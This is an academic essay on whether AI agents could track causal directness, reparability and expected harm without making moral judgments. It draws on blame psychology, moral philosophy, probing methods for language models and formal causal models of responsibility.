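# Whether AI systems can track blame-relevant features of actions without explicit moral judgment

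## Blame, its ingredients and the question for machines

Blame is the judgment that a person deserves criticism for something bad they did or allowed to happen. People usually reach it through simpler judgments, such as whether the person's action caused the outcome and whether the person intended it. Some of these simpler judgments have no moral content. For example, an accident investigator can work out which car hit which, and how fast, without deciding whether either driver behaved badly.

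Something similar might hold for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, such as deleting files, changing settings and sending messages for their users. An agent might register that an action would directly cause a loss, that nobody could restore what was lost, and that the loss would probably be large, and it might act more cautiously as a result. Whether it must also conclude that the action would be *wrong* is a separate question. The answer matters in practice because an agent that avoids a deletion for being permanent and one that avoids it for being wrong could behave alike in ordinary cases but differently in unusual ones.

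A blame-relevant feature is a property of an action or its outcome that normally raises or lowers the blame people assign. Causal directness is how immediately an agent's action produces an outcome, given the steps, other agents and choices in between. Reparability is how far anyone can undo a harm or make amends to those who suffered it, and how much effort or money that takes. Expected harm is the sum of an action's possible harms, each weighted by its probability, compared with what would otherwise have happened. A moral verdict is an explicit judgment, whether stated or only thought, that an action is right, wrong or blameworthy.

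### Cause, responsibility and blame

People conflate these three ideas in everyday speech. In *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, the philosopher Portmore distinguishes the first two using the example of someone who spreads a virus at work with no reason to suspect having it. That person is causally responsible for the spread but not accountable for it in the sense that would make reward or sanction appropriate. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) give a legal case in which police marksmen caused a barrister's death but were not legally responsible for it because they had acted in reasonable self-defence.

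A person can also be responsible without being to blame. *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, by Tomai and Forbus, summarises the psychologist Kelly Shaver's scheme, in which someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence remains responsible for the death, and the justification removes only the blame. The law in the marksmen's case attached a different label to much the same facts. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) drop the word "responsibility" from their model because they find it "hopelessly equivocal". They note that researchers have used it to mean causality, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and blame itself.

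Malle and his co-authors also distinguish blame from wrongness. A judgment of wrongness is about an action ("stealing is wrong"), while blame is about a person and depends on what that person knew, wanted and could have prevented. Someone may hold that lying is always wrong and still not blame a friend for a kind lie. Judging a person blameworthy also differs from blaming them. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out, for example, that it might be hypocritical to blame someone for a fault one shares. Judgments of wrongness and blameworthiness both count as moral verdicts, but a judgment that someone caused an outcome does not.

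### Three accounts of how people reach blame

The best-known accounts of blame come from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events. In Bernard Weiner's account, people sort causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether anyone could control them (Weiner, 2018). Observers feel anger at a student who fails an exam through laziness but sympathy for one who fails for lack of aptitude, because the second student could not have done otherwise. Yao (2023) recounts that Weiner at first treated controllability and responsibility as synonyms, then in 1995 made controllability a precursor of responsibility. In the later version, an observer decides whether a person or the situation caused the outcome, then how far the person controlled it, then whether there were mitigating circumstances, and finally judges responsibility.

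Shaver's model has more stages. The observer starts from an outcome already judged bad and looks for its cause, which "must reflect human agency" for blame to follow (Shaver, 1985, *The Attribution of Causality*). The observer then considers foresight, intention and coercion, in the order that Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) give in an appendix to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. Tomai and Forbus put foresight after intention and use it to decide the matter when intention is missing. In either order, responsibility is lowest for a person who should have known what would happen, higher for one who did know, higher still for one who intended the outcome under coercion, and highest for one who intended it freely. The observer also considers whether the person could understand that the outcome was morally wrong. Blame then follows unless an excuse ("I didn't know") or a justification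 ("it was self-defence") succeeds. Moral judgment starts before blame in this model, because Shaver (1985), in *Attributions of Responsibility*, describes assigning responsibility as itself a moral judgment.

In the third account, the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, an observer first detects that an event violates a norm and establishes that an agent caused it. The next step depends on whether the observer judges that the agent acted intentionally. If so, the observer considers only the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If not, the observer instead considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so.

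The evidence that people judge control, responsibility and blame in a fixed order is uneven. In *Attributions for Serious Illness*, Mantler, Schellenberg and Page (2003) had 222 students read about a man with AIDS or lung cancer and rate his control over the illness, his responsibility for it and his blame. On scales from 4 to 28, control averaged 14.7, responsibility 12.8 and blame 10.3. This ranking would result if each judgment required stricter conditions than the last, but also if students found "blame" a harsher word, and average ratings cannot show which judgment came first. Mantler and colleagues describe the earlier findings as equivocal. In one study, people with stigmatised conditions such as drug addiction received more blame than responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that makes responsibility a precondition for blame.

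Malle's group tested the order more directly by telling people about a bad event and recording what they wanted to know next. Participants asked about causes first, then about intention, then about reasons or preventability. The pattern held even when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. In a further experiment, participants read, for instance, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take for an accident. They were slower to revise their blame when new information moved them onto the intentional path than when it kept them on the unintentional one. These results support the path model, but they have a limit that matters for machines, which is that the participants asking for information had the task of deciding who or what was to blame. The experiments did not test whether people collect the same information when blame is not the goal.

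Researchers also dispute whether the ingredients of blame are as neutral as the stage models imply. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people quickly approve or disapprove of an event and then interpret the evidence to support that reaction. In one of his experiments, participants judged a speeding driver to be more the cause of an accident when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed the cocaine-hider drove faster and less attentively, which nobody measured. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, takes a middle position, that judgments of cause and blame may repeatedly influence each other. If Alicke is even partly right, people's judgments of who caused a harm are partly shaped by the disapproval those judgments are supposed to justify.

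### Where the three features fit

Causal directness plays a fairly small role in these theories. Shaver's model treats causation as a yes-or-no condition, and Tomai and Forbus programmed it that way. The path model allows degrees of causation, but even a modest causal contribution is enough for the observer to go on to consider intention. Alicke gives directness a larger role by counting the distance in time or steps between an act and its consequence as part of the actor's "causal control", along with the number of other causes.

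The effect does show up in data that Malle and colleagues review. Participants rated criminal liability from 0 to 11 for a man who sets out to shoot someone dead:

| What happens | Liability |
|---|---|
| The victim dies of the shot | 9.9 |
| The victim dies of an allergy to a drug given for the wound | 8.8 |
| The shot misses, and the victim flees and dies in an accident ten blocks away | 7.4 |
| The shot misses and the victim is unharmed | 7.3 |

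When a flight and an accident come between the shot and the death, the death adds almost nothing to the shooter's blame. Malle and colleagues explain much of this through preventability, since the shooter could hardly have prevented an accident ten blocks away. On their reading, directness affects blame partly through other ingredients.

The components of expected harm appear separately in research on blame. Probability appears as foresight, meaning whether the person knew, or should have known, that harm might follow. Severity has a weak effect. A meta-analysis that Malle and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, and of 0.08 between severity and responsibility. Alicke covers the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, using a story about an employer who orders a dish containing wine for an employee with a fatal allergy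 to it. Readers gave his choice more causal weight when the other dish he had considered was free of wine than when both dishes would have killed her. None of the three stage theories multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. Weiner's and Shaver's start from a bad outcome that has already occurred. The path model starts from the violation of a norm, so it also covers plans and failed attempts that hurt nobody, such as a shot that misses.

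None of these theories gives reparability a standard place. Weiner's and Shaver's stages do not include it. In the path model, repair comes up only after one person has openly blamed another, when the offender may mend the relationship through an apology, remorse or sometimes restitution. Mending the relationship is different from reversing the original damage. Reparability could count as part of severity, on the ground that a loss someone can restore is a smaller loss, but the theories do not spell this out. The case for treating it as a blame-relevant feature has to rest on other evidence.

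All three theories also describe an observer looking back at what another person has done or planned, whereas an AI agent choosing what to do next is considering its own options. The blame-relevant features apply fairly easily to that choice, but most of the excuses don't apply.

### States that guide behaviour without being statements

A declarative state has the form of a true-or-false statement that its holder asserts or believes, such as "deleting this folder would be wrong". A sub-declarative state shapes behaviour without taking that form. Portmore describes a walker who senses something slithering underfoot and leaps aside. The walker's fear represents the thing as dangerous, although the walker had no time to think "that is dangerous". Such a state can persist against a belief, as when people fear flying but judge it safe. Malle and colleagues allow for such states in blame, since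 on their account an observer may process causality or intention automatically and without awareness.

Sub-declarative states can still have moral content, however. On Portmore's account, blame can work like the walker's fear. Very young children can blame someone before they have the concept of violating a legitimate demand, because their feelings already represent the person as having violated one. If he is right, something close to a moral verdict may be present even when no verdict is spoken or conscious. A machine's written output alone therefore cannot settle whether the machine has such a state.

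### Looking inside a language model

Many AI agents run on a large language model, a program that learned most of what it represents by predicting human text. The model cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers that adjust its numbers based on the surrounding text, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece. The intermediate lists are the model's internal activity. Information about whether an action is reversible, for example, may be encoded in one of those numbers or in a pattern across thousands of them.

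A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given property from this activity. A researcher collects descriptions of actions, labels each one reversible or irreversible, and records the list of numbers $h$ that the model produces for it. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the irreversible actions and near 0 for the others, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also succeeds on descriptions it never saw in training, the activity contains information about reversibility. The model may still make no use of that information.

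Steering tests whether a model uses a feature. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researcher adds some of that direction to $h$, or removes it, while the model is running and sees whether the output changes. A careful experimenter repeats the procedure with a random direction of the same length, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. Yu and colleagues used both methods on models' judgments of responsibility and blame.

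### An agent with a full disk

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to free disk space on a shared server. One large folder has been untouched for months, but the agent cannot be certain that nobody needs it. The agent can delete the folder directly without a backup, move it to an archive on other storage, or write a script that deletes it, also without a backup, but only after an engineer approves.

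Deleting and archiving are equally direct, since nobody else's choice stands between the agent and the result, but only the archived folder can come back. Deleting and scripting are equally permanent once the script has run, but the script puts an engineer's decision in between. Expected harm can vary separately from both. Let losing a folder that someone needs count as 100 units of harm, let the delay of restoring one from the archive count as 2, and let leaving the disk alone cost nothing. With suitable probabilities all three options carry the same expected harm:

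| Option | Directness | Reparability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without a backup | High | None | 1% chance of need × 100 = 1 |
| Move to an archive | High | High | 50% chance of need × 2 = 1 |
| Script awaiting approval | Lower | None once it runs | 2% chance of need × 50% chance of approval × 100 = 1 |

If the chance of need in the first row rises to 10%, the expected harm becomes 10, but directness and reparability don't change.

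The chance that a given real folder will be needed is the same whichever option the agent takes, so the features tend to move together. If that chance is 1% and the engineer approves half the time, deleting has an expected harm of 1, the script 0.5 and the archive 0.02. An agent that picks the archive might be responding to permanence, to expected harm or to both. It might also have concluded that deleting other people's files is wrong. The choice is the same in every case, so telling these explanations apart requires tests for tracking. A system tracks a feature if it has an internal state that varies with the feature and uses that state because it varies in this way. The question is whether a system can respond to differences in causal directness, reparability and expected harm without judging any of its options to be right, wrong or blameworthy.

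## Tracking a feature versus judging an action

To track a feature, a system must have a state that varies with the feature, and it must use the state because of that variation. The state must also be capable of being mistaken. For instance, a state that normally occurs with irreversible actions must be able to occur when the action is reversible.

These conditions follow Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which is about when part of a language model represents a property of a text. Harding takes the conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and calls them information, use and misrepresentation. Harding offers them to philosophers as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, but suggests that experimenters could treat them roughly as a definition.

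### A thermostat and a spam filter

Variation alone is a very weak condition. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* describes a common kind of thermostat in which a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and works a switch that controls the furnace. The thermostat's plastic casing also expands slightly as the room warms, so a precise enough instrument could read the temperature from it. But the furnace would run just the same if the casing never expanded, because the thermostat uses only the strip to control it.

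The strip's reading can also be wrong. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the strip bends as it would in a warm room and the furnace stays off, even if the room is cold. A thermostat therefore tracks room temperature under this definition. The definition is deliberately easy to meet, because tracking does not require understanding or belief.

The possibility of error needs its own condition because some notions of information exclude error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard example that smoke carries information about fire. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that carried information in this strict sense could never be in error.

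A spam filter shows why the word "because" matters in the second condition. Suppose a filter learned to score messages from examples that users had marked as junk, and it blocks any message that scores high enough. Most of those examples were also fraudulent, so the score varies with fraud. The filter uses the score, but it does not track fraud, because training shaped the score to match what users called junk and its correlation with fraud is accidental. The filter blocks honest advertising that users dislike, and it lets through a fraudulent letter that looks like personal mail.

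A researcher could misread an AI agent in the same way. If people condemn most of the irreversible actions in the agent's training text, an internal state that tracks permanence will also correlate with condemnation. To tell which of the two the agent uses, the researcher needs cases where an action is one but not the other, such as someone shredding their own old letters, which is irreversible but not condemned.

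The filter will sometimes block a friend's message about a raffle prize. On Harding's approach, which fixes the task first, this is an error because the filter's task is to catch junk, and blocking the message makes it worse at that task. This approach avoids what philosophers call the disjunction problem, in which one could deny the error by saying that the score stands for "junk or raffles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes attempts to solve the problem within theories that explain what a state means by what causes it.

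*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this part of Harding's scheme, arguing that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. That may be right as a theory of representation, but errors are too useful to leave out when telling features apart. If an agent deletes a folder without hesitation because the folder's name contains "backup", when no other copy exists, the mistake is good evidence about what the agent's state responds to.

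### The argument in three premises

The argument that a system could track blame-relevant features without reaching a moral verdict has three premises:

1. Someone can specify causal directness, reparability and expected harm in non-moral terms.
2. A system can hold and use information specified in this way.
3. Using that information to choose or revise an output is not yet judging the output wrong.

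If all three are true, tracking without a verdict is possible. Whether any particular AI system works this way is a matter for experiment.

#### Is harm already a moral idea?

The first premise is easiest to defend for causal directness. An engineer can count the steps, other agents and choices between an action and its outcome without consulting any moral rule, even though norms influence people's everyday judgments of cause. The reparability of a lost file can also be assessed without a moral rule, since it depends on whether a copy exists and how long it takes to restore. Making amends to a person is harder to describe in non-moral terms, because what counts as enough may depend on what the offender owes.

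Calling a change a harm means saying that it is worse for someone, so estimating expected harm already involves an evaluation. A designer could replace harm with something measurable, such as the hours of work needed to recreate what was lost. But the designer presumably chose that measure because lost work is bad, and so made the evaluation earlier.

A better reply is that evaluations need not be moral. Frost harms a crop without wronging the farmer. Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, give the example of a little dog that fears a big dog. Its fear involves evaluating the big dog as worth fearing, but not judging anything right or wrong. The first premise requires only that harm be non-moral in this sense.

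The psychologist Turiel and colleagues, as summarised in Fitzpatrick's *Animal Morality*, hold that moral judgments concern harm and fairness, while judgments of etiquette do not. On that view, a system that sorts actions by harm is at least working with the subject matter of morality. But people can deal with that subject matter without making moral judgments about it, as a surgeon does when estimating the risk of nerve damage. On Turiel's account, people also treat moral judgments as universal, more serious than other rules and independent of what any authority says, and an estimate of harm has none of these features.

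The premise is weaker when a system has to compare unlike harms. To compare a lost photo album with a day's delay in paying wages, someone has to decide how much each matters, and that decision may express a moral view about whose interests count. But once a designer has set the scale, a system can apply it without making that decision again.

#### Can a system hold and use the information?

Ordinary software already tracks blame-relevant features of actions without making moral judgments. Many file managers ask for confirmation before erasing a file permanently but not before moving it to a recycle bin. The program stores whether the file will be recoverable and acts on that information.

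Holding the information is close to trivial for a language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a model's internal activity contains as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. By the same reasoning, if a description makes clear that a deletion is permanent, the model's activity will normally contain that fact. It is less clear whether the model uses the fact and whether it keeps it separate from morality. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted utility, probability and morality from language models as separate concepts. This suggests that models can keep such concepts apart, but researchers who look for three concepts can find three patterns even if the model always uses them together. If a model could not separate "permanent" from "wrong", the argument would fail for that model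 but still hold for the file manager.

#### Is a score a verdict in disguise?

The third premise is the most contested. Take the agent with the full disk, and suppose its developers add up the three features. Directness and permanence each run from 0 to 1, and all three options have an expected harm of 1:

$$S = \text{directness} + \text{permanence} + \text{expected harm}$$

If the script's directness is 0.5, deleting the folder scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, running the script scores 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and archiving scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A rule that blocks everything above 2.75 forbids only the deletion. A critic could argue that this rule amounts to a moral verdict, because the score rises with the things that raise blame and the rule forbids high-scoring actions.

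A system can block an action without judging it, as a lift does when it won't move because it is overloaded. The expected-harm score also leaves out much of what verdicts depend on. Suppose an engineer deletes a folder with the agreement of everyone who uses it, and a saboteur secretly deletes a similar one that is equally likely to be needed. Both deletions get the same score, but most people would condemn only the saboteur. A broken promise that harms nobody would score close to zero, but many people would still call it wrong.

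This reply works for a simple sum of features but is less convincing for a score that developers have fitted to people's ratings of wrongness, with extra terms for consent and intention. The system would use that score because it varies with those ratings, so by the definition above it would track what people call wrong. Whether it would also *judge* actions wrong depends on how else it uses the score. The score would look more like a judgment if the system applied it to other agents' actions as well as its own, kept to it after an authority gave permission, and used it as a reason to blame.

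The line between tracking a feature and judging an action may not be sharp. If Portmore is right that a feeling can represent someone as having violated a legitimate demand, a state could have moral content without taking the form of a sentence. The third premise is true of the file manager and the simple sum, but we would have to check whether it is true of a system that learned its own way of combining the features.

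### Responding to what makes an act wrong

Ethicists draw a similar distinction for people. Someone who refuses to do something because it would hurt a friend is responding to a feature that makes the act wrong, which philosophers call concern for morality *de re*. Someone who refuses because it would be wrong is responding to wrongness as such, which they call concern for morality *de dicto*. The two concerns usually occur together, so philosophers look for cases where a person has only one.

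The best-known case comes from Mark Twain's novel about Huckleberry Finn, a white boy who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he is stealing from Jim's owner and that stealing is wrong. He looks for an excuse, finds none, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he cannot do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads this as soft-heartedness that happens to produce a good result.

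Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, reads Huck's case differently. During their time together, Huck keeps noticing, without ever thinking it over, that Jim is a person much like himself. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would think absurd. On this reading, his reluctance comes largely from seeing Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes helping him right. Huck responds to the feature that matters even though he explicitly judges that he is doing wrong and, as Arpaly stresses, does not believe at any level that he is doing right.

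Arpaly also describes the reverse case, in which someone acts on a moral verdict but is unmoved by the features that actually make an action wrong. Ron, an extremist, thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim belongs to his own group. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she belongs to the group and he wants to do the right thing.

A later paper, Arpaly's *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, proposes a way to tell the two kinds of concern apart. In its example, a clever teacher convinces two good people, Diana and Deirdre, that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about morality as such, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about the things that make actions right or wrong, still refuses. A researcher could similarly give an AI agent persuasive arguments that a deletion is morally fine, without changing the facts about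 whether it is permanent. The result would need careful interpretation, since the agent might start deleting merely because it took the arguments as permission.

Some philosophers reject Arpaly's conclusion about Huck. Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth, meaning it earns the person moral credit, only if the person knows it is right and acts out of concern for doing right. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reports a similar objection from the philosopher Zoë Johnson King, who holds that Huck does the right thing by accident. Her objection accepts that the features of the act move Huck and denies only that he deserves credit. The third premise requires only that those features move him. Most of this literature deals with right actions, but Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, extend it to wrong ones and argue that more than one kind of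 motive can affect an action's moral worth.

Huck is a fictional character, so his story can show only that such a mind is conceivable. He also has moral concepts, though he applies them badly, so his case doesn't tell us whether a creature without any could respond to the same kinds of features.

### Animals without moral concepts

In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012) distinguishes a moral agent, who is responsible for what it does, from a moral subject, who is sometimes motivated by moral considerations. He argues that some animals could be moral subjects because they could have emotions with moral content.

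Rowlands and Monsó explain how an animal's emotion could track a moral claim without the animal having moral concepts. A capuchin monkey receives cucumber for a task that earned another monkey a grape, and eventually throws the cucumber at the researcher. If the monkey is indignant, its indignation can be mistaken in two ways. It is "misplaced" if the facts are wrong, for example if the other monkey got cucumber too. It is "misguided" if the evaluation is wrong, for example if this monkey never did the task and so deserved no grape. If the indignation is not misguided, it must be true that the researcher has wronged the monkey. Rowlands and Monsó say that the emotion then "tracks" this moral claim, even if the monkey cannot think it.

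Here the word describes a logical link between an emotion and a claim, whereas the definition above describes a state that a system uses. Even a thermostat can have such a logical link: if it is right to switch on the heating, the room must be too cold. The argument therefore depends mostly on the further claim that the animal has a real emotion, directed at the right thing and reliably produced.

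An experiment by Masserman and colleagues in 1964 shows how hard that is to establish. Monkeys refused to pull a chain that gave them food once they found that it also gave another monkey an electric shock. One went without eating for twelve days. The psychologist Marc Hauser suggested that the monkeys might simply have found it unpleasant to watch another animal being shocked. Rowlands and Monsó reply that this draws a false contrast between finding another's distress unpleasant and caring about it. Parents find their children's screams unpleasant too, and the unpleasantness is part of how they care.

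The reply may successfully defend the idea that the response is moral, but it doesn't establish what the monkeys were tracking. If a recording of shrieks would have stopped them just as well, and a monkey suffering silently would not have, they were tracking the noise, just as the filter tracked junk and not fraud. Rowlands and Monsó take no position on what motivated the monkeys.

Other sceptics set a higher standard for moral motivation. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that moral agency begins when a creature can step back from a motive and ask whether it *should* act on it. Rowlands and Monsó answer that stepping back does not guarantee control, because people's thoughts about their motives can drive them just as the motives can. Sorell, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*, requires only that certain kinds of reason produce the behaviour. Rowlands accepts this condition and thinks some animals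 meet it. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects that the creatures Rowlands describes respond *to* moral reasons without acting *for* them. Unlike the sceptics, Ring thinks some animals can be responsible for what they do.

Delon poses a dilemma. If animals act for moral reasons, it is hard to explain why nobody should hold them responsible. If they are not responsible, "acting for moral reasons" must mean something weaker than it first seemed. Fitzpatrick thinks much of the dispute is about how to define "moral", and recommends asking whether animals have precisely defined psychological mechanisms.

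Fitzpatrick's question suits the three-premise argument better. Korsgaard denies that animals are moral agents, but they could still track harm without making a moral judgment about it. Arpaly, whom Delon quotes, raises a more serious doubt. She thinks a dog's mind cannot track such things as increasing utility or respecting persons, so the dog would miss the features themselves. Causing another animal pain is a much simpler feature, but a system without moral concepts may still be unable to track some blame-relevant features.

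### Four tests for later evidence

Evidence that a system tracks a feature without judging should meet four tests. A researcher should be able to read the feature from the system's internal activity, and changing that activity should change the system's behaviour. Both results should hold when nobody has asked for a judgment, and they should still hold after moral words are removed.

Harding shows how a probe can meet the test of reading out. Let $Z$ be the label, such as reversible or irreversible, and $h$ the internal activity. The information that the activity carries about the label is

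$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activity is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than this remaining uncertainty. If half the actions are irreversible, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.7 bits. By itself this proves little, since the activity inherits so much from the sentence. The probe might only have learned to spot the word "permanently", which is why it should also face descriptions that convey permanence in other ways.

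The test of changing behaviour checks whether a system uses the information its activity carries about a property. Harding proposes reducing that information, as measured by every plausible probe, while leaving the rest of the activity alone. If the system then does its task worse, it was using the information. Leaving the rest alone is hard because the same activity carries information about many properties. An intervention on permanence might also alter the model's state for wrongness, so the researcher should check that a probe for wrongness gives the same readings before and after. A useful variation is to plant an error by making the activity indicate "recoverable" while the text describes a permanent deletion. An agent that tracks reparability should then become more willing to delete.

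Both results also need to hold when nobody has asked the model for a judgment. A model asked whether a deletion is wrong may infer that the deletion is permanent only because it has to answer that question, much as the participants in Malle's experiments gathered information because they had to assign blame. The prompt should therefore give the model an ordinary task, such as freeing disk space. This removes one reason for the model to judge the deletion, though it might still do so without being asked.

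Researchers could repeat the experiments with moral words such as "wrong", "theft" and "victim" taken out of the descriptions, but the verdict may remain, because a reader can condemn a theft described only as taking someone's bicycle. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure what a model's activity adds beyond a chosen baseline. A researcher could train one probe to predict permanence from people's verdicts about each action, and another to predict it from the verdicts and the model's activity together. If the second probe predicts better, the activity contains information about permanence that the verdicts do not. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher would then have to remove the model's own state for wrongness and see whether the model still handles permanent deletions more cautiously than reversible ones.

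## Causal directness

People may call a harm "direct" to mean that little happened between the act and the harm, that nobody else was involved, that the person used force, or that the person caused the harm by acting rather than by letting it happen. A researcher testing whether an AI system tracks directness has to separate these meanings, because the system could respond to one and not the others.

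### Five senses of "direct"

The agent with the full disk can illustrate most of the senses of causal directness. Physical force has no obvious counterpart in software, so the example for that sense uses a technician instead.

| Sense | More direct | Less direct |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps in between | The agent deletes the folder | The agent changes a setting, and the nightly clean-up deletes the folder |
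| No other agent in between | The agent deletes the folder | The agent writes a script, and an engineer approves it |
| Harm as a means | The agent deletes the folder because that frees the space | The agent frees space by updating the storage software, and the update happens to wipe the folder |
| Physical force | A technician smashes the disk | A technician wipes the disk remotely |
| Action | The agent deletes the folder | The agent doesn't cancel a clean-up that will delete the folder |

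Causal directness, as defined earlier, covers only intermediate steps and other agents' choices. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect depends on its place in a plan, and the act can cause the harm equally directly in both cases. But all five distinctions seem to affect what people think of an act, so a careless test could easily measure one instead of another.

In the shooting cases that Malle and colleagues review, liability fell when an allergy came between the wound and the death, which is evidence about the effect of intermediate causal steps. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern take an example of an intervening agent from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is dying, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold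 that only the second person caused the forest fire, even if the first one intended it.

Researchers have also studied physical force, using dilemmas in which harming one person saves others. *Moral judgment reloaded* reports that people were less willing to do harm when it was personal, avoidable or a means to the good result. Greene and colleagues proposed that personal force explains why people accept some of these sacrifices and reject others. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* argues that force does not account for all the results from the original dilemmas. It seems to matter more whether the agent redirects an existing threat onto the victim. The dilemmas can also change several things at once. In one from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, a driver can hit an old lady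 directly or hit a scaffold that collapses and kills her. Using the scaffold removes the personal force but also adds a causal step.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used a language model to write dilemmas from causal diagrams. They asked 100 people to rate ten of the dilemmas, each in eight versions that varied three factors separately. In one dilemma, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily close a popular recreational space. The closure is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, and is either avoidable or certain to happen anyway because of a city mandate. Noor either does the renovation or fails to stop a colleague from doing it.

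Participants rated acts as less permissible by 0.09 points when the harm was a means (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16) and by 0.24 points when it was avoidable (0.18 to 0.31). Fränken and colleagues had also expected people to judge actions more harshly than omissions, but they report no clear effect. They estimated that actions were slightly more permissible, by 0.08 points. Many earlier experiments found the expected pattern, which psychologists call omission bias. The results may differ because Fränken and colleagues used only stories with mild harms.

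The largest of these effects, avoidability, concerns whether the harm would have happened without the act. Formal accounts of causation begin with this question, which is separate from whether the act was "direct" in any sense.

### Structural causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations that determine some of them from others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give the example of a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes, $M$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and $F$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, then

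$$F = \max(L, M).$$

If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, then $F = \min(L, M)$. The equations run only in one direction, since dropping a match can start a fire but starting a fire some other way doesn't drop the match. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed home, one sets $M$ to 0 and works out $F$ again.

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose that lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops a match. The wet forest burns only if both happen, so both pass the test. In the dry forest, either one alone would have started the fire, so neither passes, and the test implies that the fire has no cause.

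Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired this by applying the test under altered circumstances. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause after all. This repair needs a restriction to avoid counting too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, yet Billy didn't break it. A good model therefore also records whose rock hit, and the definition requires that a candidate cause still produce the outcome when facts like this stay as they actually were. Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw could not have broken it.

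### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no definition into a scale. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. Then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

and the degree is 0 if the action is not a cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before a sixth could defeat him by switching. So $k = 5$ and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that each voter in a 1001–0 vote has a degree of 1/501, and notes that these numbers do not act like probabilities. They are also not shares of a fixed total, since the six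 decisive voters' degrees add up to 6.

The measure matches some human judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted the responsibility people assigned to each player better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

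Despite its name, "degree of responsibility" has no moral content. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better term. They also use the measure to check computer programs, where moral blame doesn't apply. If a program must reach some condition at least once and does so in three of its states, each of those states has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. A low figure can reveal a redundant part of the program or an incomplete requirement.

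They define a "degree of blame" as well, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what it believes beforehand:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_i P_i \times r_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of each possible situation and $r_i$ the degree of responsibility in it. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows who it is. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A program could calculate this figure without representing anything as wrong, so the word "blame" in a system's code or documentation is not evidence of a moral verdict.

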